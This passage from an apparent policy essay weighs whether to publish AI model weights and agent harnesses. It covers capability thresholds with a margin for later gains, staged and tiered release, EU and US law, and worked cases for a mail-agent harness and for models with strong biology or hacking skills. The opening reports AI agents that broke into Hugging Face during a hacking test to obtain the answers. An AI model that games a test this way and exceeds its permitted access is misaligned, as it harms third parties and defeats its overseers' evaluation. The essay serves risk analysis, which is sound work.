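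The attackers turned out to be agents running on OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI explained that the agents had been taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. As the letter's signatories would have predicted, keeping the weights private didn't prevent a serious attack. But it meant that one company was running the agents and could stop them. If a stranger had been running them on their own copy of the models, no developer could have stopped them.

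### Thresholds, stages and tiers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to doing something different, such as keeping the weights private. The developer has to set it before the tests, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used such a threshold, but the company didn't disclose exactly where it was.

For a hosted model, the developer can compare today's score with the threshold and test again later. Published weights need a margin, because people will go on improving them. If c is the score after the developer's own best attempt at misuse, g is the further gain that others may achieve later, and T is the threshold, the developer should publish only if

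c + g < T.

GLM-5.3 shows roughly how large g can be. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it from GLM-5.2 by further training alone, without changing the architecture. In about two months, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone with GLM-5.2's public weights and similar resources could have attempted the same. Few criminals have staff like Z.ai's or a similarly large collection of training tasks, but some governments do. If a test of GLM-5.2 in June had allowed a margin of ten points for further training, that margin would have been 20 points too small.

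Staged release means giving a few people access first and widening it if nothing goes wrong. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, while it strengthened the safeguards and tested them with vetted security partners. That is better than no delay, but it's hard to see what two weeks could achieve, since many maintainers need months to fix a bug and any safeguards in the weights can be removed. Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards weak even when intact, bypassing them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful.

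A staged release works best when what the developer learns in each stage can change the next. If the developer publishes the weights on a fixed date whatever the testers find, the first stage only delays the release. A hosted stage is especially useful because the developer can watch how people use the model and still withdraw it.

In tiered release, the amount of access depends on the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. Less dangerous models would be fully open, and more dangerous ones would have restricted access. Without a common standard, a company can currently publish a model after hardly any testing, even if another company would consider it too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that licences can fill the gap. Meta's licence forbade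 military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The weakness of tiers is that even the strictest developer can't impose them on the rest of the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", less than a month after his company had signed the letter. His warning is compatible with the letter, which only opposed a ban.

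### What EU and US law require

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act (2024), developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to businesses building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data.

This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55 their developers have to run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether the weights are public or not. At six operations per weight per token, a model like GLM-5.3, which uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, would cross the line after

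10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 42 trillion. Computation is a rough guide to danger, since GLM-5.3's hacking score more than doubled through a round of further training alone. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users, because nobody can monitor open weights after release.

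The United States has no general federal law on publishing weights. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 letting the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House gave companies the details in August, after a meeting with technology firms described in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Participation is voluntary and limited to American closed models with the most advanced hacking skills. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt, although the government may review them later if their abilities jump. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders know it only from the press.

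Judged by reversibility, this exemption covers the wrong models. The government tests closed models, which their developers could withdraw if something went wrong, but not open models, which nobody could withdraw. The exemption makes sense only if open models remain much less capable than closed ones, and even then a review would have to begin before the release of an open model that closes the gap.

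California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not its weights are open. The US federal AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed weights, but not of published weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

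### Releasing a mail-agent harness

Suppose a small team has written the harness behind the accounting firm's assistant and is deciding whether to publish it. The marginal risk is low, because criminals already have plenty of software for sending mail automatically, and the harness doesn't make a model any better at biology or hacking. Some harnesses do make a model better at hacking. Hugging Face thought its attackers' system was built on a harness for security research, and a program that helps a model find and chain exploits needs the same kind of assessment as a model with those skills.

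The mail harness mainly puts its own users at risk, so the team should first ask whether the firm would stay safe if an attacker had read every line. If the harness still blocks a forbidden message when a stranger's email makes the model request one, publication adds little risk. If the firm's safety depends on nobody noticing an unusual instruction in the prompt, the team should repair the design before deciding anything else.

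The team would publish the harness, the default policies, the specifications and any proofs. Each operator would keep its own tokens, client list and filter settings private. Before publishing, the team has to search the project's whole history as well as its current files, because version-control software keeps old copies. If a programmer saved a real token in the code and later deleted it, anyone who downloads the history can find it. The team should revoke the token as well as remove it from the history, because someone may already have copied it.

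Next, the team should run the same AI scanners that attackers will use and fix what they find. It also needs a private address for bug reports and someone with the time to answer them. A project that can't release a fix within days might publish a smaller harness with fewer tools, so there is less to maintain. Closing the code instead would do little to protect a harness that firms install on their own servers.

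Finally, the team should publish its test results, including the failures and the number of attempts, and sign each version so that firms can recognise an impostor's copy. The AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless they have a high-risk or prohibited use or fall under its transparency rules. The accounting firm still has duties to its clients, whatever licence its software has.

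If the release goes badly, the team can fix the code, tell operators to narrow their permissions and publish a new version. Some firms won't install it, so the harm isn't fully reversible, but every firm that does is protected.

### Releasing a model with strong biology or hacking skills

Suppose a developer has trained a model that beats every open-weight model at biology and hacking. Publishing its weights can't be undone, so before release the developer should complete the testing that a harness project could partly postpone. It should run a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and add a margin for future improvement. If the result with that margin is below the threshold for both biology and hacking, the model's benefits probably justify publishing it with its documentation and a signature.

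If it doesn't, the two subjects call for different treatment.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer leave the skill out? | Partly, by filtering the training data or using a method such as GRAM | Hardly, because it overlaps with ordinary programming |
| How quickly can defenders respond? | Often in years | Often in days or weeks, if someone is paid to do it |
| Do defenders need to run the model themselves? | Some researchers do | Often, as Hugging Face did |
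| Does waiting make release safer? | Only slowly | Yes, as maintainers fix the bugs that the model can find |

For biology, the developer could publish a version that was not trained on the dangerous material and offer the full model to vetted researchers through a hosted service. The reduced version has to pass its own worst-case test, which includes retraining it on whatever material an attacker could realistically get and testing it with web search. If it crosses the threshold, the developer should keep the weights private. Waiting for a competitor to publish something similar wouldn't change that, since each extra month could do very large harm and defences improve slowly.

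For hacking, it is more promising to delay release while defenders fix vulnerabilities. The developer can host the model, give security teams and maintainers early access, and publish the weights once the most widely used software has been scanned and repaired. The timing should depend on how many fixes people have installed, since a fixed date may arrive before the maintainers have caught up. In the meantime, someone else may release an open model of similar ability, which would lower the marginal risk of publishing this one. The developer would still have to check that its own model adds little, because a model with a higher benchmark score may be able to take over a server when the other can only find a bug.

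Some defenders will want their own copies before then, for the same reasons as Hugging Face. The developer could give the weights to a limited number of them under contract, but each copy is another chance of a leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of losing the file in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one leak among k recipients is

1 − 0.98ᵏ.

That is 18% for 10 recipients and 64% for 50. These percentages are only illustrations, but Kerckhoffs worried about the same pattern with codebooks. A developer who shares weights with 50 organisations should already be prepared for the weights to become public. If the model is too dangerous for that, it would be better to let defenders use it on the developer's servers, with identity checks and looser filters for those who pass.
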